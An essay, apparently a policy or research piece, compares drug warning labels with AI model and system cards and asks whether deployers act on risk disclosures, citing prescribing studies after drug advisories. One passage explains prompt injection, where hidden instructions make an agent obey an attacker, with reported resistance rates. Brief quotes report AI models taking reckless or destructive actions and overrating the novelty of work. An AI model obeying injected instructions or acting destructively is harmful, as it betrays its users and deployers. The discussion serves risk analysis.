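# Do Risk Disclosures in AI Documentation Change How Deployers Behave?

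## What risk disclosures are and who is meant to act on them

A risk disclosure is a statement, by a product's maker or a regulator, of what can go wrong with the product, for whom and under what conditions. Examples include the warnings in a medicine's official prescribing information and the passages on failures and limits that AI companies publish alongside their models. In both fields, the writer has little control over how the product is used. A drug company is not present when a doctor prescribes its medicine, and a company that sells access to a language model may never see the claims-handling assistant that an insurer builds on it. A disclosure therefore has an effect only if someone, such as the doctor or the insurer, reads it and acts differently as a result.

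Medical researchers have decades of prescription records, which they can use to check whether doctors prescribed a drug less, or to different patients, after a warning came out. Few studies have tested whether organisations that receive an AI model's documentation act on it. Medicine is the obvious place to look for guidance, but drug warnings and AI documents are produced differently and have different readers, which affects how well lessons from medicine apply to AI.

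### How a drug label comes about

In the United States, a drug's label is its official prescribing information, a document of many pages written for professionals, not the sticker on the bottle. The manufacturer drafts it and submits it with the application to sell the drug. Reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compare the draft with the trial data, which the company must also hand over, and argue with the company about the wording. The drug goes on sale only once the FDA has approved the text.

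A drug's label can change after approval. Trials before approval typically enrol a few thousand people and can easily miss a harm that affects one patient in ten thousand. Such harms come to light later, through reports from doctors, patients and companies. A manufacturer that learns of a new danger can strengthen its warnings before the FDA approves the new wording, and since 2007 the agency has been able to order changes itself. Labels in the current format carry a short list of recent major changes. PrescriberPoint, a website for prescribers, reproduces the label for the blood thinner warfarin in *Get your patient on Warfarin Sodium*. The changes listed there include a September 2016 entry on calciphylaxis, a rare condition in which calcium deposits block small blood vessels and skin dies, and a May 2017 entry on dosing in patients with kidney impairment.

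The most serious risks go into a boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a US drug label, printed inside a black border. Marks and Weiss (2010), two FDA officials, wrote in *Boxed Warnings and Other FDA Communication Tools* that a box is especially useful when careful use can prevent a serious harm or make it rarer, for instance by choosing patients well, monitoring them, or keeping them off certain other drugs. The anti-clotting drug prasugrel had a box from its first day on sale, but the FDA more commonly adds one later, after it has received reports of harm and confirmed the risk, and it often works out the response with the company. Doctors may still prescribe a drug with a boxed warning, which Marks and Weiss stressed is not a contraindication (a situation in which doctors should not use the drug at all).

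The FDA also has faster ways than the label to disclose risks. It sends safety advisories, which are notices of newly found risks in medicines already on sale, by email, text message and web feed. Some go out before its review is finished, so a doctor may hear of a possible risk before anyone has established whether it is real.

A label also states the purposes, patient groups and doses the FDA has approved for the drug. Prescribing outside them is off-label use, which is legal in the United States and common.

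### Providers, deployers and end users

A provider is an organisation that makes an AI model or system and writes its documentation, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI model or system in its own product or work, such as a hospital that buys a transcription tool or a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on Anthropic's Claude models. An end user is a person who uses the system a deployer has put into service, such as a bank customer who asks the assistant about an overdraft. One company can be both a provider and a deployer, as OpenAI is when it offers its own models to the public through ChatGPT.

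The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines "deployer" more narrowly, to cover only those who use an AI system under their own authority in the course of their work. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model and sells it under its own name is instead the provider of that product and has heavier duties. The bank with its home-made assistant may well be a provider too. Such companies matter a great deal for the effect of disclosures because they decide what the model can access and who can use it.

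### What providers write

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed the model card, a short structured document in which a provider describes a model's purpose, performance, limits and risks. The proposal included a list of out-of-scope uses. Out-of-scope use means using a model for a purpose that its documentation excludes or does not cover, and it is the nearest AI equivalent of off-label prescribing.

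Model cards are most common for models that anyone can download, many of them from Hugging Face, which hosts a large public library of them. Hugging Face's *User Studies* (2022) reports a survey of eight people, including engineers, a lawyer and a policy manager. Respondents ranked the section on bias, risks and limitations second among the sections they would look at first, and rated it the hardest to write. Hugging Face responded with a tool that suggests ready-made text for that section based on the type of model, or default text if the author names no type. An author who accepts the suggestion publishes a risk disclosure that describes models of that type in general, and readers can't easily tell that it wasn't written for that particular model.

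A system card is longer, sometimes hundreds of pages. Providers publish one with a major model to report on its safety tests, known failures and safeguards. The AI Research Center (2026) argues in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* that the term should mean a description of a whole product, including its filters, tools and monitoring, as the name suggests. Providers use the term more loosely. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 covered a product that sent each question to one of several models, while Anthropic uses the term for documents on a model's capabilities, its safety tests and the decision to release it.

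The looseness has practical consequences for deployers, who assemble their own systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where a safety prompt accompanies every conversation, than through the programming interface without one. Most companies that build on Claude use the programming interface, so the more reassuring result describes a set-up they do not have unless they write a comparable prompt.

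System cards can be frank about risks. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, for example, Anthropic listed "reckless or destructive actions" as a remaining risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards at length, quoted a passage from the November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) in which Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers with only a shallow bearing on the problem and overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. A pharmaceutical company that uses the model to survey the literature would want to know this, but the passage is in an assessment of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. System cards serve regulators, researchers and journalists as well as customers, and the information a deployer needs may be in a section that deployers have no reason to read.

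Instructions for use are closer in purpose to a drug label. The AI Act defines them as the information a provider gives deployers about a system's intended purpose and proper use. For general models, the nearest equivalent is the guidance that providers write for developers. In Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a developer can look up a problem, such as the model stopping before it finishes the job, and find a section on how to fix it. The guide also has a section on approvals, for developers who want a person to sign off steps as the model works. Much of it is about getting better work out of the model, though, and it covers risk along the way.

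An acceptable use policy is a provider's list of uses that it forbids or restricts. Unlike the other documents, it is part of the contract, and a provider that catches a breach can cut off access. The policy can also require specific actions. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in September 2025 required deployers who gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice through Claude to have a qualified professional review the output first, and to tell the consumers that AI had helped produce it. Anthropic lists its system cards in the same menu as this policy and its commercial terms, so a deployer's lawyer and its engineers may start from the same page and read different documents.

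### Who checks the text

Usually nobody outside the provider approves these disclosures. There are exceptions where AI falls under older rules, as when the FDA reviews the labelling of software it clears as a medical device. Some newer laws require providers to publish or supply certain documents, but no regulator approves the wording of a system card before a general-purpose model goes on sale.

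Outsiders test the models, but the provider still chooses what to print and what to conclude. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 draws on work by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. According to the commentator Mowshowitz, Anthropic's staff gather a good deal of data, the numbers rise with each model, and the company then decides whether the model has crossed one of its own risk thresholds. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good but the one on the model's capacity for autonomous research was wrong. An FDA reviewer with a similar objection to a drug label could have held it up.

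The AI Research Center calls a model card a disclosure rather than a certification. It also cites the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which compared such documents and found that they vary so much in breadth and depth that a reader often cannot tell whether the provider never tested for a missing risk or left it out of the document. Drug labels have a fixed order of sections, so a reader can at least see when something is missing.

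Providers can, however, correct their documents quickly. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and logged six amendments by the end of the month, including new scores for a medical test that it had run with the wrong settings. Anthropic first corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 two days after release. Most of the corrections were small, such as fixing the wrong model's name on some figures, but Anthropic also updated its description of one set of safeguards. Drug companies, by contrast, need the FDA's agreement before they can soften a warning.

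### Disclaimers for end users

All of these documents are for organisations and specialists. End users mostly see something much shorter, such as the notice under a chat window that the assistant can make mistakes and that important answers need checking. The notice doesn't mention any particular risk, group of people or condition. Similarly, the warfarin label is for the prescriber, while American pharmacists give patients a plain-language Medication Guide.

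User-facing disclaimers and system cards raise separate questions. People notice or miss a line under a chat window within a few seconds. A bank's decision to change its product after reading a system card depends on who reads the card, whether that person can alter the product, and what the change would cost. Experiments on disclaimers are far easier to run, but they provide little evidence about how deployers behave.

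### Warfarin and GPT-6 Astra side by side

Warfarin prevents clots and strokes, but the gap between too little and too much is narrow. It received a boxed warning in 2006, after about half a century on sale. The box on the current label warns that the drug can cause major or fatal bleeding and that other drugs and changes in diet affect the INR, a measure of how slowly the patient's blood clots. It directs prescribers to monitor the INR regularly and to instruct patients on how to lower the risk and which symptoms to report. An older label for a brand of warfarin, *Coumadin Tablets*, had a longer box that listed thirteen risk factors for bleeding, including age over 65 and cancer. The current box has a cross-reference after each point instead. The summary at the front of the current label, in FDA's *Warfarin Sodium Tablets*, opens with a notice that it does not include everything a prescriber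 needs.

The AI example is prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file so that an AI agent reading it obeys the attacker instead of its user. Any deployer whose product reads outside material and can also send messages or spend money has reason to worry about this attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens its passage on prompt injection by stating that Astra is the company's most robust model yet. Astra resisted an automated attacker built by OpenAI 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%.

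| | Boxed warning on warfarin | Passage on prompt injection in the Astra card |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | The manufacturer, in wording agreed with the FDA | OpenAI |
| Who checked it | FDA reviewers, before publication | OpenAI ran its own tests and, with the security-testing firm Gray Swan, further ones; no outside body approved the text |
| What the reader should do | Test the patient's INR regularly; instruct the patient | The account of OpenAI's own tests contains scores and no instruction |
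| What happens if the reader ignores it | The pharmacy still fills the prescription; the patient may bleed, and a court may later look at the label | The model still runs; an attack may succeed at the expense of the deployer or the end user |

Neither text can force anyone to act on it. The third row shows the difference that matters most for measurement. A doctor who follows the warfarin warning orders blood tests, which leave records that a researcher can count. A deployer has to decide alone what to do about the 99.79% figure. It implies that about one attack in 480 succeeded, down from about one in 27, so an agent that met 10,000 attacks of the same kind would be fooled by roughly 21 of them. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the agent can do once fooled. A careful deployer might deny it access to payments or require a person to confirm each transfer. Another might read "most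 robust" in the same sentence as permission to remove an existing check. Both would be reacting to the disclosure, but neither reaction would appear in any public record.

The Astra release also included limits that apply whether or not people read the card. The Next Web (2026) reported that access for business customers is off until an administrator turns it on. The model also refuses to write working demonstrations of security flaws. If companies that deploy Astra have fewer accidents than those that used its predecessor, the default setting, the refusals or the better-trained model could each explain the difference, even if no one read the documentation.

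## How a warning could change behaviour, and how prescribers differ from deployers

Six things have to happen before the prompt-injection figures in the Astra card lead a bank to have a person approve every transfer. The card has to reach someone at the bank, who has to notice the figures, understand what they imply for the bank's own assistant, and believe them. The bank then needs an alternative, such as running the assistant without access to payments, and a reason to accept its drawbacks. A doctor goes through the same steps with a new drug warning, though the alternative may be as simple as prescribing a different drug.

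Workplace safety researchers worked out a similar sequence long before AI companies wrote system cards. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) organised studies of warnings around a model in which a message travels from a source through a channel to a receiver. The receiver has to pay attention, understand, believe and feel motivated before any behaviour changes. Wogalter and colleagues (2002) published a diagram with a distributor and an employer between the manufacturer and the end user. A deployer is in much the same position as an employer who buys a machine and sets rules for the staff who run it.

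### Losses along the way

Suppose each step succeeds for 80% of the people who got through the one before. Of 100 doctors who ought to act on a warning, 80 receive it, 64 notice it, 51 understand it, 41 believe it, 33 have an alternative and 26 act. Perfecting one step, say by rewriting the text until every reader understands it, raises the total only to 33%. A step that is much weaker than the rest limits the total. If only 20% of readers have a workable alternative, fewer than 7% act, and no wording can raise that figure above 20%.

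The 80% is an invented round number, but measured losses in medicine are of a similar size. Mickan, Burls and Glasziou (2011), in *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines*, reviewed 11 studies covering 29 recommendations to doctors and found a median adherence of 34%. They tracked four steps (awareness, agreement, adoption and adherence), so a success rate of about 76% at each would produce their figure. For drug recommendations, the largest loss came between adopting the advice and following it consistently. Scott and Glasziou (2012), in *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine*, described a "leaky pipe" of seven steps, the last two of which depend on the patient agreeing to the treatment and then sticking to it. These numbers are a rough guide at best for warnings, because following a guideline often means doing something for every eligible patient, whereas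 following a warning may only mean avoiding a drug in a few.

Many warnings fail because prescribers miss or forget them. European doctors received a letter and educational material about the risks of valproate, an epilepsy drug that can harm a baby in the womb. In the survey reported in *Effectiveness of risk minimisation measures for valproate*, 57.9% recalled the letter and 40.2% recalled neither. Those who recalled both did better on questions about the risks, though well-informed doctors may be more likely to remember receiving the materials. In Malaysia, only 20.7% of the doctors and pharmacists surveyed for *Enhancing medication risk communication in developing countries* were aware of such letters.

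For AI, the later steps look at least as doubtful. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), a review for the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, describes an experiment with 23 people who work with data and AI. Some received a dataset with documentation and others received only the dataset. Those with documentation were more likely to notice ethical problems unprompted, but both groups had trouble planning how to act on what they noticed.

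The chain also leaves out people who change course without reading the warning. A doctor may prescribe differently because the warning led a pharmacist to query a prescription or a hospital to take a drug off its standard order form. How much weight to give such indirect routes is one of the main disputes between critics and defenders of disclosure.

### The case against mandated disclosure

The American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that laws requiring disclosure almost never achieve their purpose. Success, they wrote, needs "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by lawmakers, disclosers and readers. After surveying research on loans, medical consent, contracts and many other areas, they concluded that the method itself is at fault and that better drafting would not solve the problem. Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote in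 *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "cannot be fixed".

Part of their explanation is that people don't want to make the decisions that disclosure leaves to them. In one study they cite, patients scored 80 out of 100 on wanting information about their illness and 33 on wanting to make the decisions themselves. Another part is that facts are a poor substitute for experience. An expert recognises a new case as a familiar type and knows which facts to ignore, and a form can't teach that. People also often fail to act on their intentions. About 15% of those who left investment seminars planning to change their investments did so.

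Ben-Shahar and Schneider aimed their argument at laws that protect novices dealing with specialists. Doctors are specialists, and most AI documentation is voluntary, so both cases fall partly outside its scope. Their point about expertise even suggests that warnings should work better on doctors than on borrowers. It is less encouraging for deployers, who may know insurance or banking thoroughly but have no past cases to draw on for a model released last month. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also cite a study of the specialists who choose health plans for large employers, which is about the closest their evidence comes to a deployer picking a model. Only about a fifth used any system for weighing one feature against another, and 12% decided on a single factor such as cost.

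### Intermediaries and authors

The main rival account is the "action cycle" in *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), in which users respond to new information and disclosers then respond to the users. Its model success is Los Angeles County, which from 1997 made restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. Restaurants with an A took in more money, those with a C took in less, hygiene improved and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. Diners saw the grade at the door, when they were choosing where to eat. Reports on medical errors in hospitals failed, partly because doctors, insurers or emergencies usually determine which hospital a patient goes to.

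Some users can learn about a risk without reading the original disclosure. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) points out that third parties can translate complicated disclosures, as when environmental groups rank polluters. In AI, a commentator such as Mowshowitz reads a system card of several hundred pages, and an engineer at a deployer reads the commentary. A large corporate customer can also ask a deployer what it has done about a risk the provider disclosed.

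Ben-Shahar and Schneider countered that watchdogs mostly rely on their own tests and would manage without the disclosure, and that sophisticated buyers can negotiate private terms that do nothing for anyone else. The second objection applies well to AI documentation, since a big bank may obtain contractual protections that a small software firm never hears of. The first applies less well, because outsiders can test a released model but depend on what the provider publishes to learn how it behaved during training.

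Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the people who disclose. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) called this the "telltale heart effect", after the Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart. They cite a study that compared fast-food chains in places that required calorie counts on menus with chains elsewhere. The chains that had to post counts added healthier main dishes, although most research finds that customers barely respond to the counts. However, average calories per main dish changed no differently in the two groups, because the highest-calorie dishes gained calories. Some chemical companies also cut toxic emissions once they had to report them, before the public or the press reacted.

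Whether AI developers respond this way is unclear. Winecoff and Bogen found mixed evidence that writing documentation makes developers more careful. In one study, Wikipedia communities that deliberated together while documenting a model made better-informed choices about its design. In another, at a commercial organisation, business demands largely determined what the documentation contained, whatever its writers thought. Disclosure can even make the discloser behave worse. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people imagined advising someone who was guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar, and earning a bonus if the guess was too high. They considered it less unethical to mislead someone who knew about the bonus. A provider that has disclosed a fault in its system card might likewise feel less obliged to repair it, but this is a guess, since the experiment concerned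 conflicts of interest rather than product faults.

In *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book, Bubb (2015) accepted much of their criticism but rejected their conclusion. He wanted researchers to test each disclosure to find out which work. In one such test, reported by Loewenstein and colleagues, simplifying a letter about a tax credit raised take-up by 6 percentage points from a base of 14%, and a more complicated letter lowered it by 4 points. So drafting can matter a good deal, though about four in five people who got the simpler letter still did not claim the money.

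### Why more warnings can tell a reader less

Overwarning is a problem even for a perfectly diligent reader. If a document lists 10 risks and 2 of them matter to a particular deployer, each listed risk has a 20% chance of mattering. Adding 90 remote risks lowers that chance to 2%, even though the longer document is accurate and still includes the 2 important risks.

Suppose that investigating one risk costs the deployer $1,000 in staff time, and missing an important one costs $20,000. Working through the short list costs $10,000 and avoids $40,000 of losses, while working through the long list costs $100,000 and avoids the same losses. A deployer that cannot tell which entries matter does better to skip the long list, even though it then misses the 2 risks it needed to know about. Reading part of the list helps little, because if the order is random, the first 10 entries have only about a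 19% chance of including an important risk. This problem affects even careful readers, and boredom and carelessness add to it as people meet more alerts.

Given that sum, the remedy is to separate the few serious risks from the rest, as a boxed warning does. Readers who stop at the box have still seen the serious risks. This works only while regulators keep boxed warnings short and rare. A long list does little harm to somebody who is looking something up, such as a doctor checking whether two drugs interact. It harms readers who open the document to find out what to worry about, as companies choosing a model usually do.

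People who write warnings have little reason to limit how many they add. Ben-Shahar and Schneider complain that drug warnings already numb their readers, and Bubb calls the general problem "overgrazing on the disclosure commons". Each warning uses attention that all the others need, while its writer loses almost nothing by adding it. Fear of lawsuits also encourages writers to add more.

### Prescribers and deployers compared

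If the chain is roughly right, the differences between the two kinds of reader should strengthen or weaken particular steps.

| | Prescriber | Deployer | Effect on the deployer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the text | The FDA | Usually the provider alone | Weaker |
| How often the product changes | Hardly ever | Every few months | Weaker |
| What the reader can do about a fault | Change the dose, monitor the patient, or choose another drug | Restrict the system, add checks, or choose another model | Stronger |
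| People affected by one decision | One patient | Everyone who uses the product | Stronger but more erratic |
| Whether the maker can see the use | No | Partly, if the model runs on the provider's servers | Could go either way |
| Professional duty | Personal, under a licence | Spread across an organisation | Weaker |

The first difference is in how much reason each has to believe a warning. A doctor can rely on the FDA's review, while a deployer has to take the provider's word. This disadvantage is partly offset because risk disclosures exist to admit failures, and a deployer will reasonably give more credit to an admission of failure than to a claim of record robustness.

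Frequent model releases make any one document less worth studying. Anthropic published system cards for three versions of Claude Fable in 2026, the first in June and the third in November. A deployer who expects a new model by the autumn may prefer to wait for it to fix a disclosed problem. But someone has to make a decision at each upgrade, and a document that arrives then is more likely to influence it than one that arrives between upgrades.

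The strongest reason to expect warnings to change deployers' behaviour more than doctors' is that deployers have more ways to respond. A doctor can't prescribe warfarin without the bleeding risk, but a deployer can avoid using a flawed model for tasks where the flaw would do harm. However, designing around a flaw costs money and may need engineers the deployer doesn't have. It also requires understanding the flaw, which is harder from outside the company that built the model. Winecoff and Bogen found that practitioners often skim the documentation and then ask the developers in a meeting. Deployers can seldom do this when the developers work for another company.

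A deployer decides for all of its customers, so it has more reason to spend time on a warning than a doctor deciding for a single patient. But having so few deployers also makes the overall response harder to predict. If 10,000 doctors each have a 26% chance of acting, very close to 2,600 will act. If 10 companies serve the whole market and each has the same 26% chance, there is a 5% chance that none of them acts, and a fair chance that most customers' safety depends on one or two companies.

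A provider that can see requests to its model can enforce its acceptable use policy, which gives deployers a good reason to read the policy. This oversight can also make deployers complacent if they assume the provider will catch whatever goes wrong.

Duty affects the last step, the reason to act. A doctor who ignores a boxed warning may have to answer for it personally to a patient, a licensing board or a court, while an engineer who skips a system card usually answers to a manager who has a launch date to meet. Winecoff and Bogen found that compliance often motivates AI practitioners more than ethical concern does, and that organisations rarely prioritise documentation unless a regulation or a client requires it. These findings are mostly about people who write documentation, but the people who read it probably don't give it much higher priority.

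### Five predictions

The argument so far yields predictions that prescription records, experiments or studies of deployers could contradict.

1. After an official drug warning, a minority of prescribers change what they do. The change is largest where the warning names a particular group of patients and doctors have an easy substitute. A weak response despite an easy substitute would point to losses earlier in the chain.
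2. Adding minor risks to a document lowers the response to the major ones, and moving the major ones to the front recovers part of the loss.
3. Deployers that act on a disclosure mostly keep the model and change what surrounds it. Figures on which models companies use will therefore show little, even if permissions and review procedures have changed a good deal.
4. Deployers respond more to a risk that appears in a contract, a legal duty or a customer's questionnaire than to the same risk in a system card.
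5. Providers change their products more while preparing a disclosure than deployers do after reading it. If so, safety improves about as much for deployers that never opened the document as for those that studied it.

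## What happened to prescribing after official drug warnings

Prescription records can test the first of these predictions, that a minority of prescribers change what they do after a warning. The best available estimate is that prescriptions fell by an average of about 6% over the year after a regulator's safety advisory. Prescriptions for some drugs fell by more than a quarter, while those for a few rose. These figures depend heavily on how researchers calculate them, because doctors often have other reasons to stop prescribing a drug around the time of a warning.

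### Separating the warning from the trend

Comparing average prescribing before and after an official warning usually exaggerates the warning's effect, because warnings tend to come late. By the time a regulator acts, prescribing may already be falling because researchers have published the danger and newspapers have reported it. Canadian pharmacies dispensed far less of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in October 2007 than in May, and the official warning came in November. Use kept falling until 2010, but *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* could not establish whether the warning had added to the decline.

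An interrupted time series compares prescribing after the warning with what the earlier trend would have produced. For an invented drug, the steps are these:

1. Count the prescriptions in each of the 24 months before the warning. Suppose doctors wrote 1,240 per 100,000 people in the first month and 10 fewer in each month after that.
2. Fit a line to those months and extend it past the warning, allowing for seasonal swings and for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble one another. Leaving out the month of the warning itself, the line predicts an average of 940 over the next 11 months.
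3. Compare the prediction with the actual figure. If doctors wrote 893 a month, prescribing was 5% lower than the old trend implied.
4. Repeat the calculation for a control, ideally a country whose regulator gave no such warning at the time. If prescribing there fell 2% short of its own trend, something other than the warning was probably at work in both places, and the estimate drops to 3%.

A before-and-after comparison of the first country's figures would show a fall of 21%, most of which would have happened anyway.

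When prescribing of a drug is already rising, a simple before-and-after comparison can instead understate the effect of a warning. English family doctors were prescribing more of the bladder drug mirabegron every month when, in September 2015, European regulators sent a letter ruling it out for people with severe uncontrolled high blood pressure. Its share of bladder prescriptions kept rising, but a time-series analysis in *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* (Moriarty, Razzaque and colleagues, 2018) found that growth had slowed slightly, from 0.29 to 0.26 percentage points a month. The study had no control, so even that small change may have had another cause.

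Regulators often disagree about whether to warn, so countries that issued no warning can serve as controls for those that did. These controls are imperfect because a Canadian doctor may hear about an American warning and act on it, which makes the warning's effect in the United States look smaller than it was.

### The average effect

In *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation* (2022), Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues applied this method to advisories that regulators in Canada, Denmark, the United Kingdom and the United States issued between 2009 and 2015. They screened 128 advisories and kept 24. Among other exclusions, they left out advisories on little-used drugs, on drugs used mainly in hospitals and on several drugs at once, and cases where another event, such as a second advisory, happened within six months. These exclusions make it easier to attribute a change to the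 advisory, but they also remove some drugs whose dangers drew repeated attention, and the response may have been largest for those drugs.

For 14 of the 24, the control was another country. The other ten had no suitable country, so the researchers used an earlier period, usually from the same country, and checked how far prescriptions differed from the projection when there was no advisory. This shows whether the projections tend to be wrong, but it can't detect the effect of an event that coincided with the real advisory, such as the launch of a rival drug.

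After the 20 advisories that gave no advice about dose, the average change in prescriptions was −5.83%. The 95% confidence interval runs from −10.93% to −0.73%, so the true average could be nearly twice as large or close to zero. The average change in the controls was −0.43%, which suggests that the projections were sound.

Changes in prescribing varied widely between drugs. Prescriptions fell by more than 5% after eight of the 20 advisories and by more than 10% after five. Before adjustment for the controls, prescriptions of the diabetes drug pioglitazone fell by 29.2% after an advisory about bladder cancer, while those of methylphenidate, a drug for attention disorders, rose by 5.5% after one about sexual side effects. Chance explains only about 2% of the variation between drugs, so the average change is a poor predictor of the change after any single advisory.

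The 6% fall could mean that one doctor in 17 stopped prescribing a drug altogether or that every doctor stopped prescribing it for one patient in 17, so it also doesn't show what share of doctors responded.

For the four advisories that covered dose, Morrow and colleagues counted daily doses instead of prescriptions. The average change was −1.93%, with an interval from −17.10% to +13.23%, which is too wide to show whether doses rose or fell. One of the four was the FDA's January 2013 advisory on zolpidem, a sleeping pill that can impair thinking. Doctors moved towards weaker pills, as advised, but the average quantity dispensed went up, and the total amount dispensed rose by 17.77% relative to the control.

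### Explicit advice and "be aware" messages

Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing*, reported much larger effects. They collected 40 published studies of 25 British risk communications and re-analysed those with enough data, measuring the change in prescribing after 12 months. Where regulators restricted or changed the approved uses of a drug, prescribing changed by 34% in the intended direction. Where they only asked doctors to "be aware" of a new risk, it changed by 11%. Morrow and colleagues made a similar comparison among their 20 advisories without dose advice, so the two sets of results can be compared. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

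| Type of warning | Weatherburn and colleagues | Morrow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Drug withdrawn from sale | −78% (−96 to −60) | Not studied |
| Explicit advice that affects which patients get the drug | −34% (−55 to −12) | −11.13% (−17.31 to −4.96) |
| Information only, or (in Morrow) advice that concerned few patients | −11% (−15 to −8) | −4.04% (−10.50 to +2.41) |

The British figures are about three times as large in both comparable rows, probably because of which warnings were studied. The smaller figures are the better guide to the effect of an ordinary warning. Of the 40 studies, 26 dealt with four kinds of drug: painkillers, antidepressants, contraceptive pills, and antipsychotics for people with dementia. Researchers tend to pick warnings that attracted attention, and journals may be more willing to publish a study that finds an effect. Morrow and colleagues chose their advisories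 by fixed rules and covered 19 classes of drug. Weatherburn and colleagues also had no control countries, and they rated most of the studies at high risk of bias because other events might have caused the changes.

The results from Morrow and colleagues weakly support the British review's finding on explicit advice. Their published intervals imply a gap of 7 percentage points in favour of advisories with explicit advice, though the data are compatible with anything from 16 points in favour to 2 points against. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), but this is not evidence that explicit advice makes no difference, because only five advisories were in the explicit group and results varied a great deal within both groups. The sample also contained only one major restriction, on the antifungal ketoconazole, whereas the British studies included several, such as the one on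 antidepressants for young people.

In both studies, effects were about three times as large when the advice was explicit. Some of that difference is probably due to the wording. But regulators give firm instructions when the danger is serious and the evidence strong, and doctors might have responded to the danger and the evidence however the regulator phrased the warning.

The same doubt applies to comparisons of how warnings were sent. In the British review, letters sent directly to health professionals were followed by a 47% change in prescribing, and items in drug bulletins by a 13% change. Regulators reserve letters for more serious matters, which could explain the difference, but when Weatherburn and colleagues looked only at restrictions on a drug's use, the changes were still 42% for letters and 17% for bulletins.

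### Advice to test, to avoid combinations and to spare some patients

Doctors could have followed seven of the advisories in Morrow's study perfectly and barely changed how much they prescribed in total. Five gave advice only for patients who had already had the side effect, and two gave advice for under 2% of patients. It therefore helps to sort warnings by what the regulator wanted doctors to do.

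*Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, 2011) reviewed 49 American studies of FDA drug warnings and appeared in full in 2012. Warnings that asked for extra laboratory or clinical tests had no large or lasting effect on testing, and repeating the request added little. The full version reported that these warnings generally led doctors to prescribe the drug less. Warnings against prescribing two drugs together reduced joint prescribing, but slowly, with most of the significant declines coming after more than a year or after repeated warnings.

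Warnings about a particular group of patients often reduced prescribing sharply in that group. Prescribing also fell, though by less, among patients the warning did not concern, which researchers call spillover. A summary for the US government's health research agency, *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, cites the warning against antipsychotics for older people with dementia as an example of advice about a subgroup. Spillover is harmful if the other patients needed the drug, and the best-known dispute over such harm concerns antidepressants.

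Across all the studies, specific and repeated messages worked better than vague or single ones. Doctors also dropped a drug faster if they had an alternative, which fits the earlier prediction about easy substitutes. But the review found that patients and physicians were largely unaware of the specific recommendations. Many doctors seem to have learned that a drug was suspect but not what the FDA wanted them to do about it, which would explain both the spillover and the missing tests.

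Testing also creates work that no one is clearly responsible for. *How direct healthcare professional communications are operationalised by general practitioners*, an Irish survey of family doctors and pharmacists, concluded that it would help to clarify who in general practice and hospitals is responsible for acting on safety letters, and to build the advice into electronic patient records.

The poor record on testing counts against the prediction that deployers will mostly keep a flawed model and add checks around it. Doctors found it easier to drop a drug than to keep prescribing it with more monitoring. However, engineers can build some checks into the product once, while a doctor has to remember the blood test for each patient. Checks that depend on staff reviewing the model's output can be forgotten just as the blood test can.

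### New patients and existing ones

In a recent study, about one in six American asthma patients was taking the drug montelukast. In March 2020 the FDA announced a boxed warning about depression, aggression and suicidal thoughts, after milder alerts in 2008 and 2009. Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma*, followed roughly 600,000 to 750,000 insured patients with asthma in most months from October 2017 to December 2022.

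Before the warning, 5.8 of every 1,000 non-users started montelukast each month. The rate fell by 1.7, or nearly 30%, immediately afterwards and stayed down. The share of all patients taking the drug did not drop at once but began to decline gradually. By the end of 2022 it was about 152 per 1,000, 5% below the modelled 160 at the start of the study. Use had been rising slightly before the warning, so the fall would be larger against the projected trend, but the rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

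A doctor can easily choose another treatment for a new patient. But a patient who has taken montelukast for years without trouble has some evidence that it is safe for them, and many such patients were taking it because other treatments had failed. Some of those who continued may not have heard about the warning. Dusetzina's review also found larger changes among new users. If deployers behave similarly, a disclosure will matter much more to a company choosing its first model than to a company that has already built a product on a model.

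Covid-19 disrupted American medicine in the same month as the warning, so Shanmugam and colleagues also looked at other asthma medicines that patients don't inhale. Use of these continued to rise, which makes the pandemic an unlikely explanation for the fall in montelukast use. However, the pandemic may have affected a drug that doctors start in a routine appointment more than one that specialists give to severe cases.

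The study also did not measure how doctors responded to the firmest part of the FDA's advice, because it followed only patients with asthma. The agency asked doctors to decide case by case whether to prescribe montelukast for asthma, but to reserve it for hay fever patients whom other treatments had not helped.

### Declines that began before the warning

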